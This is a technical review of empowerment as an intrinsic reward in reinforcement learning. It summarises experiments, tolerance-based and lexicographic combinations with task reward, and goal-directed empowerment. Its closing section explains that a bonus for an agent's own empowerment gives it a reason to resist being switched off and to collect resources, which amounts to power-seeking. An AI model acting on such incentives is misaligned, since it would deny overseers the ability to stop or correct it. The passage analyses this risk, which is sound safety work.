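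EAC needs the second model because it learns partly from stored experience. Earlier versions of the policy chose the stored actions, but the information term has to describe the current policy. EAC therefore samples a new action from the current policy, predicts the resulting state, and uses the inverse model to estimate how easily the action can be inferred from that prediction. Baram and colleagues, who added the same information term to soft actor-critic, avoided the predictive model. They used the stored transitions and reweighted each by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take the stored action than the earlier policy was.

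EAC also supplies the bonus in ACIE, the method that adds empowerment to SAC's reward. EAC runs in the background with α = 0 and β = 1 while SAC learns the task.

The proofs do not apply to these versions because they assume a finite list of actions, which limits the information term to log |A|. With continuous actions, p and π are probability densities, and their ratio can grow without limit as the inverse model becomes more precise. Leibfried and colleagues limited how narrow the distributions from the policy and the inverse model could become, which they say made training more stable. These limits also help determine how large the information reward can get.

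### Results on simulated robots

Leibfried and colleagues tested both methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three pendulum problems and a set of walking and running robots. They used ten random seeds for each method and compared the results with those of three standard algorithms, SAC, DDPG and PPO. They expected empowerment to help most at the start of training, when the policy is still poor.

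On the pendulum problems, EAC and ACIE had the same early lead over the existing algorithms. On the harder robots, EAC had a clear early lead in the four-legged Ant, whereas ACIE's gains came in Hopper and Humanoid. By the end of training, EAC was better than DDPG and PPO on every task except Hopper. This excludes DDPG's result in Ant, where DDPG failed to learn and the researchers omitted it. Neither EAC nor ACIE consistently beat SAC.

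SAC is the most relevant comparison because it already has an entropy bonus. In a nearly deterministic simulator, different forces usually produce different movements, so the information term behaves much like entropy. This may partly explain why EAC and SAC finished so close together. Leibfried and colleagues attribute the result to a possible conflict between reward and empowerment.

The main graphs show the best 100-episode average reward each method had reached so far, so the curves cannot fall, even if a robot learns to walk and then forgets. The paper also includes graphs of the current reward, which better show how stable the methods are.

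The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019 and published the reviews. All three reviewers had doubts about the experiments. One noticed that SAC scored about 4,000 on the running robot HalfCheetah, against about 8,000 in the paper that introduced SAC, and at first recommended rejection. The final version of the paper says that other people had also failed to reproduce the higher score, that the difference came from the random seeds, and that the comparison is still fair because every method used the same seed settings. That is reasonable, but if seeds can halve a score, small differences on HalfCheetah are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

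Another reviewer thought that empowerment added little to SAC or even made it worse, but raised the paper's score after the authors replied. The remaining reviewer, who supported acceptance, asked how much the agent loses by looking only one step ahead, and whether errors in the learned models might hurt its performance. The paper doesn't measure either effect. The same reviewer expected empowerment to be more useful to an agent learning several tasks, since it takes a lot of computation for only one. Leibfried and colleagues list this as future work, and all their robot experiments involve one task at a time.

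### Work since 2019

Apparently nobody has published an independent replication of EAC or ACIE. The closest later test is by Baram and colleagues, who studied redundant actions and did not present their method as empowerment. In one of their test worlds, which has four rooms, the agent starts in the bottom right corner and the goal is in the top left. They gave the agent many identical copies of the action "right", so an entropy bonus encourages it to choose "right" repeatedly, away from the goal. They report that rewarding information instead of entropy helped in this world, and also in Atari games and MuJoCo. The four-room world favours their method because it was built to contain the problem the method solves, but it does show when the choice between the two bonuses matters.

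Lucas and Precup extended the equation in a different direction in September 2026. They study plasticity, the information that flows from what an agent observes to what it does next. Empowerment measures the flow in the other direction. Their equation rewards the agent when the new state makes its next action easier to predict:

V(s, a) = max over π of E[log( π(a' | s, a, s') / q(a' | s, a) ) + γV(s', a')],

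where q is the probability of the next action a' before anyone sees the new state s'. They prove that this equation also has a unique solution, but the best policies are very different. An agent needs to vary its actions in a given state to have any effective empowerment. For plasticity, Lucas and Precup show that a policy with no randomness of its own is always among the best, because the variety can come from the environment.

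In Lucas and Precup's two-state world, the policy that maximises plasticity reaches about 0.92 bits of plasticity but has no effective empowerment. In a larger world, a plasticity-seeking agent chooses a room where every action sends it to a random cell over one where it can move freely. An empowerment-seeking agent would choose the other room. Lucas and Precup do not include the task reward, and they leave the balance between reward, empowerment and plasticity to future work.

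*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which does not focus on empowerment, argues for adjusting the weight of an intrinsic reward automatically. Designers usually fix this weight by hand, but the best balance may change between tasks, stages of training and even states. Leibfried and colleagues had hoped that a changing balance would improve their agents' final performance. However, their proofs hold only for fixed α and β, and each new ratio has its own optimal values. A schedule that lowers β to zero would restore the ordinary task, with empowerment affecting only how the agent learns it.

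## Using empowerment to speed up the learning of a task

A task has a sparse reward if the agent receives nothing until it succeeds. For example, a robot in a maze may get a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Until it first reaches the goal, every corridor yields the same reward, and random movement may never take it there. Empowerment varies throughout the maze, so it can guide the search. Once the agent has found the reward, the designer can remove the empowerment term so that the agent learns the original task.

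### Why explore from empowered states

Garg and colleagues argue that some states give access to much more of the world than others. For example, a robot that picks up a key can open a door to a new room. Methods that treat all unexplored states alike put as much effort into exploring dead ends as into getting the key.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that highly empowered states are central, meaning that the futures available from them spread widely in all directions. They also show that a state's empowerment measures how much time the agent saves, on average, in reaching future states by committing to a skill. Their guarantee that highly empowered states help with an unknown reward does not extend to continuous worlds, so for robots the case for exploring from these states rests on experiments.

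Having control is also different from gaining information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off permanently, or play with the display, which responds to its buttons in a way the agent already knows. Empowerment is one bit when the display is about to respond and zero at all other times, so every empowerment-maximising policy skips the inspection. If the alarm stays silent, the agent never finds out whether it will ring.

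This example limits the argument for empowerment, because an agent in an empowered state can do many things but may already know what each of them leads to. It doesn't favour the usual alternatives, though, since Viteri and colleagues show that several rewards for rare or surprising observations fail on the same machine.

For some years, researchers have used empowerment to guide exploration. Kumar's *Empowerment-Driven Exploration Using Mutual Information Estimation* (2018) applied it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' *Information Prioritization Through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) used it in agents that learn a model of the world from images. According to Garg and colleagues, both methods estimate the empowerment of the agent's current policy from the agent's interaction with the environment. Garg and colleagues aim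 to estimate E(s) itself, using only existing recordings.

### Estimating empowerment from recorded data

The recordings consist of transitions (s, a, s') from an unknown policy, with no rewards and no record of the policy's goal. This is a problem for the usual estimators, which have an agent carry out a skill and then check whether the skill can be identified from the outcome.

Garg and colleagues get round this by learning where each skill would lead if an agent followed it. For each skill z, they define the occupancy p^z(s⁺ | s) as the probability of finding the agent in s⁺ at a random future time, with nearer times more likely. It satisfies

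p^z(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ)·1[s⁺ = s] + γ E[p^z(s⁺ | s')],

where 1[s⁺ = s] is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman equation in which being at s⁺ takes the place of a reward. A network can therefore learn it by temporal differences, which means correcting the prediction for one state with the prediction for the next.

Suppose a skill moves along a corridor by one cell per step and γ = 0.9. The agent's current cell has an occupancy of 0.1, the next cell 0.09 and the one after that 0.081. The network can learn the last figure as 0.9 × 0.09 from a recording of a single step, so a skill can combine parts of different recordings into a path that none of them contains.

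The full method has three parts:

1. Two networks learn the occupancies, one for each state and the other for each combination of state and action.
2. A policy with 50 skills learns to make the skills distinguishable, by choosing actions that reduce the overlap between their occupancies. A penalty keeps it close to the recorded actions, because the occupancy predictions are unreliable for actions that nobody tried.
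3. After a million training steps, the mutual information between skill and future state under this policy serves as the estimate of E(s).

With 50 equally likely skills, the estimate is the average over z of

E[log p^z(s⁺ | s) − log (1/50) Σ_z' p^z'(s⁺ | s)],

where s⁺ comes from the occupancy of skill z. It is zero if all the skills lead to the same places and log 50, or 3.91 nats, if their destinations never overlap. To make sampling easy, the networks represent every state as a point in a learned space with 256 dimensions, and the future of each skill as a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. Two skills are easy to tell apart when the centres of their clouds are far apart.

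Nobody can compute the true empowerment in these continuous worlds, so Garg and colleagues judged the estimates by whether they were high in the expected places. In a maze, the estimate peaked at the two corridor junctions and fell in corners and dead ends. In a maze with teleporters, it fell sharply at each entrance, since the agent cannot control where it comes out. When a four-legged robot dribbled a ball, the estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped when it kicked the ball away and rose again once the robot caught up.

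The penalty for departing from the recordings needs careful tuning. In one set of football recordings, the play near the ball was mostly dribbling. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong, every skill became dribbling near the ball, so the skills were indistinguishable and the map showed low empowerment where it should have been highest. They estimated that the usable range of penalties spans about one order of magnitude. The noise in the actions mattered much less. Varying it from 0.0001 to 0.1 hardly changed the empowerment estimate for the maze.

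### How the other estimators failed

No earlier method could estimate the maximum from recordings, so Garg and colleagues adapted four methods that normally learn from new interaction, but none of them produced a comparable map.

DADS-Empowerment assigns one of 15 skill labels to each recorded change of state, with the aim of making the labels informative. Its empowerment estimate saturated, reaching the maximum of log 15 almost everywhere. This is probably because the method can choose labels freely after the change is recorded, without a policy that has to carry them out.

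The other three methods measure how much a single recorded action reveals about the future. CF-Empowerment trains a network to match actions with later states, and its estimates captured the broad trends but were very noisy. CF-FlowBC-Empowerment compares each action with seven others from a model of the recorded behaviour, so its estimate cannot exceed log 8, and it failed to produce a useful map. DV-Empowerment uses the same networks with a different bound, which had such high variance that the estimates were virtually unlimited.

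Garg and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that fresh experience would normally correct. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because three of the four methods measure the influence of one action under the recorded behaviour. That influence can be small even in a state where a well-chosen skill would give a great deal of control, so their maps might have differed from the new method's even without errors.

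### Crediting the whole trajectory

Garg and colleagues want the agent to visit empowered states often and continue from there. Adding their empowerment estimate to the task reward might make the agent never leave such a state, so they instead train a network B(s, a) to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere on the trajectory that contains the action, whether before or after it.

Suppose a robot passes through states with empowerments of 1.0, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 on its way to a goal in a dead end. These add up to 5.5. If the robot stayed at the second state, a junction, the sum would be 1.0 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 8.5, so an additive reward favours stopping there. If the reward is instead the highest empowerment reached, it is 2.5 in both cases, and the robot loses nothing by going on to the goal once it has reached the junction.

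The policy maximises

f(s, a, g) + βB(s, a) − α_ent log π(a | s, g),

where g is the goal, f is a critic that estimates how likely the action is to lead there, and the last term rewards varied actions. Because βB appears in the policy's objective and not in the reward, the critic never learns to value empowerment. The weight β falls steadily to zero over the first half of training. If it starts at 30, it is 15 after a quarter of the training and 0 from the halfway point. The agent then has the same objective as an agent that never had the bonus, although its earlier experience still affects what it does.

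Unlike potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged throughout training, this bonus can mislead the agent during the first half of training, but the agent has the second half to recover. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) describes credit assignment, or working out which actions led to which rewards, as unstable when an intrinsic reward is added to the task reward. Keeping the critic separate may avoid this problem.

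Garg and colleagues say that reducing β worked better than keeping it constant, but their published ablations cover only the action noise, the penalty for departing from the recordings and the starting value of β. The ablations also do not compare the highest value on a trajectory with an ordinary additive bonus, so the argument for preferring the highest value is plausible but not directly tested.

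### Results on robots and mazes

The experiments used four tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks that comes with recordings. An ant-like robot had to cross a maze, a point had to cross a maze with teleporters, the ant had to push a ball to a target, and a robot arm had to move a cube. Every episode started from the same position, and the agent got no reward until it reached a randomly chosen goal.

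The recordings varied in quality. "Navigate" and "play" contain long, purposeful trajectories, while "stitch" contains only short pieces. The actions in "noisy" are heavily disturbed, and those in "explore" are nearly random. Every agent, with or without a bonus, took half of each training batch from the recordings. The basic agent used contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns to recognise whether a goal is reached some time after an action. The table compares this agent with and without the empowerment bonus, over five random seeds.

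| Task | Recordings | Possible goals | Starting β | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-single | play | 30 | 10 | better |
| cube-single | noisy | 30 | 30 | better |
| antmaze-medium | navigate | 25 | 30 | better |
| antmaze-medium | stitch | 25 | 10 | better |
| antmaze-medium | explore | 25 | 10 | about the same |
| pointmaze-teleport | navigate | 41 | 30 | about the same |
| pointmaze-teleport | stitch | 41 | 10 | better |
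| antsoccer-arena | navigate | 8 | 10 | about the same |
| antsoccer-arena | stitch | 8 | 10 | about the same |

Garg and colleagues report faster learning and a higher success rate in the five improved cases. They publish learning curves but no table of final scores, so the gains are hard to quantify.

The bonus did not improve results in football, even though the estimator's map of the pitch looked convincing. This may be because the bonus mainly helps the ant reach the ball. Empowerment peaks there, so the highest value on the trajectory is already settled by the time the ant has to decide which way to push. The bonus gives little guidance on that choice, and the agent may already have learned from the recordings to approach the ball.

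Garg and colleagues also combined empowerment with two other exploration methods. Random Network Distillation (RND) rewards the agent more when one network poorly predicts the output of another, fixed network, because predictions are usually worse in unfamiliar states. Adding empowerment to RND improved the results on the cube, the ant maze and the teleporter maze. SUPE learns skills from the recordings and trains a second policy to choose among them. Adding empowerment made it learn faster on the cube and the ant maze. These gains suggest that knowing where the agent has control helps in ways that novelty alone does not.

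Garg and colleagues tried starting weights of 3, 10 and 30 on two of the nine combinations, and the choice mattered more in one than in the other. In the ant maze with "navigate" recordings, all three weights improved on the basic agent. For the cube with "play" recordings, 10 was best and 3 helped only slightly.

For the main comparison, they tried the same three bonus weights on every combination and reported the best result. This probably makes the gains over the basic agent look somewhat larger than they are, since that agent had no bonus weight to tune and, with only five seeds, the best of three results may be partly due to luck. The comparison with RND is fairer because RND also had three weights to choose from. The claim that the bonus does no harm is also based on the best of the three weights, which a designer would first have to find for a new task.

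### Pre-training before the task arrives

A designer can also use empowerment before introducing the task reward. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) first trained agents with empowerment as their only reward, then replaced it with a task reward and continued training the same network. The method needs no schedule for β because the agent never receives both rewards at once.

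Their agents moved around a grid with five actions, in episodes of 32 steps. At a horizon of 32 steps, empowerment was saturated, with nearly the same value in every cell. Schneider and colleagues therefore combined many horizons in one discounted sum,

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …,

with λ = 0.95. One-step empowerment counts in full and 32-step empowerment has a weight of about 0.20. The long horizons add nearly the same amount to every cell, so the shorter ones still decide which cells rank highest. In their tests, pre-training with a single horizon worked less well if the horizon was too short or too long, while the choice of λ made little difference.

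The researchers tested several learning algorithms. REINFORCE, the simplest, makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. It can subtract a learned baseline from those rewards to make its updates less erratic, and actor-critic methods (AC) use their critic for this. The researchers trained REINFORCE and AC agents separately for each of the 167 possible goals, with five random seeds per goal, for a total of 835 runs per algorithm. PPO, a more elaborate actor-critic method, and DQN, which learns a value for each action, received images of the grid and a new random goal in each episode.

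| Algorithm | Effect of pre-training with empowerment |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | learned the task from less data |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | learned the task from less data |
| AC | learned from less data, but with a smaller advantage |
| PPO | no clear improvement |
| DQN | learned faster and ended with better performance |

Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, so it would help least with algorithms that already do this well. Their experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because PPO and DQN also had different inputs and a different arrangement of goals. Pre-training with five-step empowerment also helped when the grid pushed the agent sideways 20% of the time, but the researchers tested this only with REINFORCE.

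Schneider and colleagues also compared two kinds of pre-trained policy. The first imitated the mixture of actions that attains the channel capacity in each state, and the second moved to states with high empowerment. Both learned new goals from less data than an untrained policy, but the second did better. This is a little surprising, because the theory in the paper's appendix supports the mixture, on the grounds that its average outcome is as close as possible to the furthest outcomes the agent can produce. Schneider and colleagues note that this theory comes from work on skills and may not apply to an ordinary policy.

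A simpler explanation also fits the results. Empowered cells in a grid tend to be central, so an agent that has learned to walk to them starts its search closer to the average goal. The study did not include agents that had practised walking to the centre or seeking novelty, so it doesn't show whether empowerment is better than other kinds of practice.

REINFORCE and AC also used 16 million steps for pre-training, and the same number for each goal afterwards. If the agent had only one goal to learn, pre-training could not reduce the total, because it would use as many steps as the later training it was meant to shorten. Spread over 167 goals, it adds about 96,000 steps per goal, which faster learning can easily offset. Pre-training therefore makes most sense when the agent will face many tasks in the same environment. It also requires a way to calculate empowerment beforehand, which was simple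 here because the researchers knew the rules of the grid.

### Empowerment in a hierarchy of subgoals

Some tasks have a sparse reward because success requires a long chain of steps. In *DECHRL*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study games in which an agent must gather wood and stone, make tools and then mine ore, and many of its actions take effect only after a random delay. Their program learns which changes cause which others and how long each effect takes. It then builds a hierarchy of policies, one for each intermediate goal.

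Empowerment helps a policy choose among its subgoals. The program estimates the mutual information between the chosen subgoal and the later value of the variable that subgoal should affect, averaged over the possible delays. The policy then becomes more likely to choose subgoals with a strong and predictable effect. The estimate uses the policy's own choice of subgoals, so it measures effective empowerment.

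Zhao and colleagues compared the program with a version that had no empowerment term. On getting stone, the simplest subgoal with reported scores for both, the two were almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.99. On making a stone axe, the full program scored 0.99 and the reduced one 0.83, and on mining silver ore they scored 0.99 and 0.93. Empowerment helped more on these later steps, as one would expect of an aid to exploration. But the comparison covers only one task with one setting of the delays, and the reduced program's score for the axe has a reported spread of ±0.17. In another experiment, a version with the learned delays but no empowerment still did better than other ways of handling delay, which suggests that empowerment is not the main reason the program works.

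### Faster learning and better final performance

The evidence that empowerment can speed up learning is fairly consistent. Learning was faster in five of the nine OGBench combinations and for most of the algorithms in the grid, and EAC and ACIE led standard methods early in training on some simulated robots. The evidence for better final performance is weaker. EAC and ACIE did not consistently beat soft actor-critic by the end of training. In the grid, Schneider and colleagues report a better final result only for DQN, and they describe the differences for PPO and DQN as comparatively minor.

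This is roughly what one would expect from a temporary aid. Once the designer removes it, the best possible policy is the same as if it had never been used, so it can improve the final result only if the agent would otherwise have settled on a worse policy or run out of training time.

Either could have happened in these experiments. The DQN agents acted almost entirely at random at first, but after 100,000 steps they made random moves only 1% of the time, so an agent that had found little by then had few chances to discover a better route. In OGBench, the success rate is an average over many goals, some far from the start. If the basic agent has not found the distant goals when training stops, its curve ends lower, even though it might have found them later. Training the basic agents until their curves stopped rising would show how much of the higher success rate comes from faster learning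 alone.

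## Putting the task first and empowerment second

Reducing β to zero protects the task by removing empowerment altogether. A designer who wants the agent to keep its options open permanently can instead use empowerment only for choices that the task leaves undecided. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the title of a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, literally describes this approach.

### Several ways to do the same job

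A robot can often do its job in several ways that differ only in details nobody has specified. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* calls the problem of choosing among them "breaking action equivalence". Salge and Polani propose empowerment as a secondary criterion, which the robot can optimise once it can ensure that the main job gets done.

In 2013, Leu and colleagues programmed a physical robot to follow a person. The task did not specify an exact path, so the robot used an empowerment map of the room to choose one. It kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person. The controller blended the map with the distance to the person, so empowerment did more than break ties between paths that served the task equally well.

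### Strict ranking

Let Q*(s, a) be the highest discounted task reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and let A*(s) be the set of actions for which this value is largest. Under a strict ranking, the agent chooses

a* = argmax over a in A*(s) of Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) E(s').

Putting the task first and empowerment second is a lexicographic rule, so called because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The rule is a general way to combine two objectives and was not developed for empowerment.

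With a discount below 1, an agent that takes only actions from A*(s) earns the full optimal return, so using empowerment to choose among those actions doesn't reduce it. When two routes are equally good for the task, this rule makes the agent prefer the one that leaves a bridge intact, which potential-based shaping does not do. The units of empowerment don't matter, because the rule uses empowerment only to rank states.

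The discount is essential, though. If the only reward is 10 at the goal and γ = 1, arriving later is worth as much as arriving now. Waiting is then among the best actions in every state, and an agent in a highly empowered state could stay there forever. With γ = 0.95, each step of waiting lowers the value by 5%, so waiting is no longer as good as moving toward the goal.

Exact ties are common in grid worlds but rare elsewhere. A goal three cells up and three cells to the right has 20 shortest routes across an open floor. A robot that moves continuously usually has a single best route, and even if two are equally good, its learned estimates of their values will differ slightly. Salge and Polani raise this objection when they consider ranking several kinds of empowerment. They expect the options always to differ slightly on the first criterion, so it would completely override the others.

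*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a general method that slightly relaxes the ranking of rewards during learning. The agent learns the most important reward first, then learns the next one more slowly while keeping its loss on the first close to the current level. The extra loss allowed shrinks as training continues.

### Allowing a small loss

A designer can also let the agent give up a limited share of the task reward. The agent then looks for the policy π with the most empowerment among those that satisfy

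V_R^π(s₀) ≥ (1 − ε) V_R*(s₀).

Here V_R^π(s₀) is the discounted task reward the agent can expect from the starting state under π, V_R* is the highest achievable value, and ε is the tolerance. This formulation is also general. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an everyday example, in which someone wants a trip to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time.

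Suppose a goal is worth 10 and γ = 0.95. The agent can reach it in six steps through a corridor or in eight through an open room. If it can move in four directions or stay still, it has three possible outcomes per step in the corridor (1.10 nats) and five in the room (1.61 nats). The corridor route is worth 10 × 0.95⁶ = 7.35 and the room route 10 × 0.95⁸ = 6.63, a loss of 9.75%. The agent therefore takes the room if the tolerance is 10% and the corridor if it is 5%. If both routes took six steps, they would have the same task value, and the agent would take the room even under a strict ranking.

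These choices assume that the agent always takes the same route. If the limit applies only to the average return, a 5% tolerance also lets the agent go through the room in about half of its runs.

Requiring a percentage of the best possible return works only when returns are positive. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the best possible return is −10, then 90% of that return is −9, which no policy can achieve. The designer has to allow a fixed loss instead, such as one extra step.

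Scoring a route by its total empowerment over time rewards delay, as a weighted bonus does, so the agent has an incentive to keep delaying until it has used up the tolerance. Averaging empowerment over the steps reduces this incentive.

A more serious mistake is to renew the tolerance at every step. An agent that waits for one step loses 5% of the current value, which is within a 10% tolerance, so it could wait forever without exceeding the tolerance at any step. To guarantee a total loss of at most δ, the limit per step has to be (1 − γ)δ. In the example, δ is 0.74 and the limit per step is 0.037. But turning towards the room loses 0.72 in one step, so the safe limit rules out a route whose total loss is acceptable. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* reports the same difficulty with an earlier method, whose guarantee requires limits that are generally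 too tight to express what the user wants. A designer can avoid the problem by comparing whole routes or by tracking how much of the tolerance the agent has already used.

### Goal-directed empowerment

Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Goal-directed Empowerment*, build a task limit into the definition of empowerment. Their quantity measures how much control an agent has left when it also has to pursue a goal:

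E_G(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s), where E[Q*(s, A₁, …, Aₙ)] ≥ Q̄(s).

Q* is now the reward the agent expects during the action sequence plus the best it can expect afterwards, and Q̄(s) is a minimum value chosen for each state. Without this minimum, the formula is ordinary n-step empowerment. The minimum applies to the average Q* across the mixture of action sequences, so the mixture can include some poor sequences if better ones make up for them.

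As in Leibfried and colleagues' method, the calculation adds a task term, here µQ*, to each score in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The multiplier µ enforces the minimum. If the ordinary mixture already meets the minimum, µ is zero. A stricter minimum requires a larger µ.

A one-step example shows how the goal reduces the agent's options. Suppose an agent in open space can move in four directions without noise, and each step costs 1. If the goal is diagonally ahead, two of the moves bring the agent closer and the other two make the journey two steps longer. If the goal is straight ahead, only one move brings it closer. The goal-directed empowerment, in nats, is then:

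| µ | Goal diagonally ahead | Goal straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| very large | 0.69 | 0 |

Catenacci Volpi and Polani found this pattern in a 23 × 23 maze with three rooms. Lines of low values ran straight across the rooms towards the goal, while cells to either side had higher values because several routes from them were about equally good. Values along these lines fell further near the goal because fewer routes meet the required standard as the agent gets closer.

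In a 9 × 9 grid where 80% of moves went as intended and the rest slipped sideways, two-step empowerment at µ = 0 averaged 1.93 bits (1.34 nats) per cell, and the mixture that produced it lost 1.78 in expected return. Both figures fell towards zero as µ increased. At µ = 128, only four cells offered any noticeable choice, about 0.4 bits each. The loss of 1.78 assumes that the agent takes two steps from the mixture and then heads for the goal as efficiently as possible. An agent that followed ordinary empowerment throughout could lose far more, because it might never reach the goal.

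### Stopping at the tunnel

A state with a high E_G offers many good options, but an agent that only seeks such states need not use any of those options. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore give the agent a separate policy that looks one move ahead and chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward, µ times the task value of the next state, and the goal-directed empowerment of the next state. The task value is an average over the mixture for that state. They first tried to make the policy and the values consistent by repeatedly recalculating both, but the results oscillated.

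They also use the same µ in every state instead of choosing each minimum directly. The definition puts the task first, but the resulting policy is closer to a weighted sum, and at low values of µ the agent may not do the task at all. In a 12 × 12 grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel:

| µ | What the agent does at the tunnel |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | stops at the entrance |
| 0.04 | goes in, but stops one cell past the entrance |
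| 0.17 | goes through and reaches the goal |

Moving one cell closer to the goal raises the task part of the score by roughly µ. The agent stops when moving to the next cell would reduce its empowerment by more than that. Q* is calculated as if the agent will head straight for the goal after the next few steps, so staying put always appears to delay it by only one step. The agent repeats this comparison at every step and never leaves, just as it would if it had a tolerance that reset at every step.

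Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stop as caution, comparing the agent to one that is not fully committed to its goal and waits where it could also pursue another. Waiting makes sense if a new goal is likely. If the goal stays the same, the agent loses another point with each step, so waiting forever is the worst thing it can do.

No value of µ works in every world. In the tunnel world, 0.17 was enough to bring the agent to the goal from every cell. In another world, which had two possible goals, an agent with µ = 6.7 still did not take the route with the highest expected reward.

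### When open options are worth their cost

An agent can prepare for a known risk without using empowerment. In the corridor example, suppose something might block the corridor just before the goal. If it did, the agent would find out after five steps, walk back and take the room, for a total of 18 steps and a value of 3.97. If the chance of a blockage is above about 21%, the room has the higher expected task reward, and an agent with an accurate model would choose it on task reward alone. Empowerment can improve on this only if the model leaves something out, such as an obstacle nobody expected or a later change of goal.

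Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested how two agents performed when the goal changed in an 18 × 18 grid. One agent took the shortest route, through a tunnel, while the other, with µ = 0.03, took a longer route around it. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random cell, and each agent planned a new route by its own method. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent with µ = 0.03 did no worse on average and may have done slightly better. But the researchers counted the return only from the moment the goal moved, which leaves out any return lost on the detour before then. The goal also moved in every run. The result is therefore weak evidence for taking the longer route, especially if goals seldom change.

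Catenacci Volpi and Polani acknowledge that an agent might get a similar benefit by simply preferring central places. However, they point out that centrality measures do not distinguish movement the agent controls from movement caused by noise.

An agent may lose little or no reward by keeping its options open while the routes to different goals overlap. In the world with two goals, the agent moved up the middle of the grid and turned towards one only when it had to choose. The route to one goal passed through cells where moves often slipped, and the route to the other passed through cells with a penalty of 1.5 per step instead of the usual 1. With µ = 10.2, the agent took the noisy route, as a reward-maximising agent would. With µ = 6.7, it took the penalised route to avoid the noise. This lowered its expected reward, because the task values already included the risk of slipping. The choice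 would be worthwhile only if the noise were worse than the model predicted.

Stronger evidence that spare options help with unexpected changes comes from a method that keeps several solutions to the same task. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, train a set of skills to be as distinguishable as possible, provided that each skill's return is within ε of the best:

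maximise I(τ; Z), where R(π_z) ≥ R(π*) − ε for every skill z.

Here τ is the whole path the agent takes, so the objective is a form of effective empowerment with a tolerance. The method first trains an ordinary agent and uses its highest return as the optimum. Each skill then learns from the task reward, and it gets an additional reward for being distinguishable from the other skills, but only in runs whose return is within ε of that optimum.

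Kumar and colleagues trained five skills for each of three simulated robots without disturbances. They then added an obstacle, pushed a joint or switched off some of the motors. The robot tried each skill once and kept the best one. It performed at least as well as soft actor-critic (SAC) with either one policy or five. Adding the two rewards was less reliable, although it did better when the walking robot's motors failed and, to some extent, when an obstacle blocked its way.

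On the running robot HalfCheetah, the best skill depended on the disturbance. Without a push, skill 5 had the highest return, at −72. With a force of 300, its return fell to −424, while skill 1 scored −223. At a force of 900, all five skills scored below −1,200, so choosing among them no longer helped much. These results come from only three random seeds per method, but the comparison with five SAC policies shows that the benefit doesn't come only from having five attempts.

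According to the paper's theory, the skills can handle a change only if the best policy for the changed world was nearly optimal in the original one and produces the same path in both. An obstacle on the shortest route meets these conditions if a slightly longer route avoids it, but a change that requires a completely different kind of movement does not.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that skills trained to maximise mutual information provide, on average, the best distribution of states from which to start adapting to an unknown reward. But it also proves that the skills generally do not include every policy that could be optimal, however many skills the agent learns.

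Empowerment can also help an agent that plans only a short way ahead. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), a planner with only a sparse task cost could not swing up a pendulum. With one search method, empowerment alone succeeded in 50% of runs, and a weighted sum of empowerment and the task cost succeeded in 95%. Ranking the task strictly above empowerment might have a similar effect. Until the goal is within the planning horizon, all plans are equally good for the task, so the planner would choose between them by empowerment.

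But many options are useless for any likely task. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with two measures that take goals into account, in random one-step worlds. The scores were correlated, but the same state scored highest only about half the time. Filling the room in the corridor example with useless switches would increase its empowerment without making it any better for reaching the goal. A tolerance limits the waste. At 10%, counted once from the start, the agent can spend at most two extra steps on the switches before it has to finish the task.

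## Adding a human's empowerment to a machine's task

The empowerment term in the combinations so far measured the acting agent's own control. If that agent is a machine working among people, rewarding it for its own control can give it a reason to resist them. A designer can instead reward the machine for how much control a person has.

### The incentive to keep control

Once somebody switches a machine off, its actions have no effect and its empowerment is zero. A bonus for its own empowerment therefore discourages the machine from obeying any request to stop. Even if its task rewards it for letting the operator switch it off, it will never do so if β is too large, just as the agent in the hub never goes to the goal.

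A machine with an ordinary task also has some reason to stay on, because it can't collect task reward after it stops. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, cite work by Turner and Tadepalli suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping many future choices open. An empowerment bonus adds a reason to stay on that is unrelated to the task and remains after the task is done. It also favours collecting resources, as the SEE agents did in Crafter. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent.

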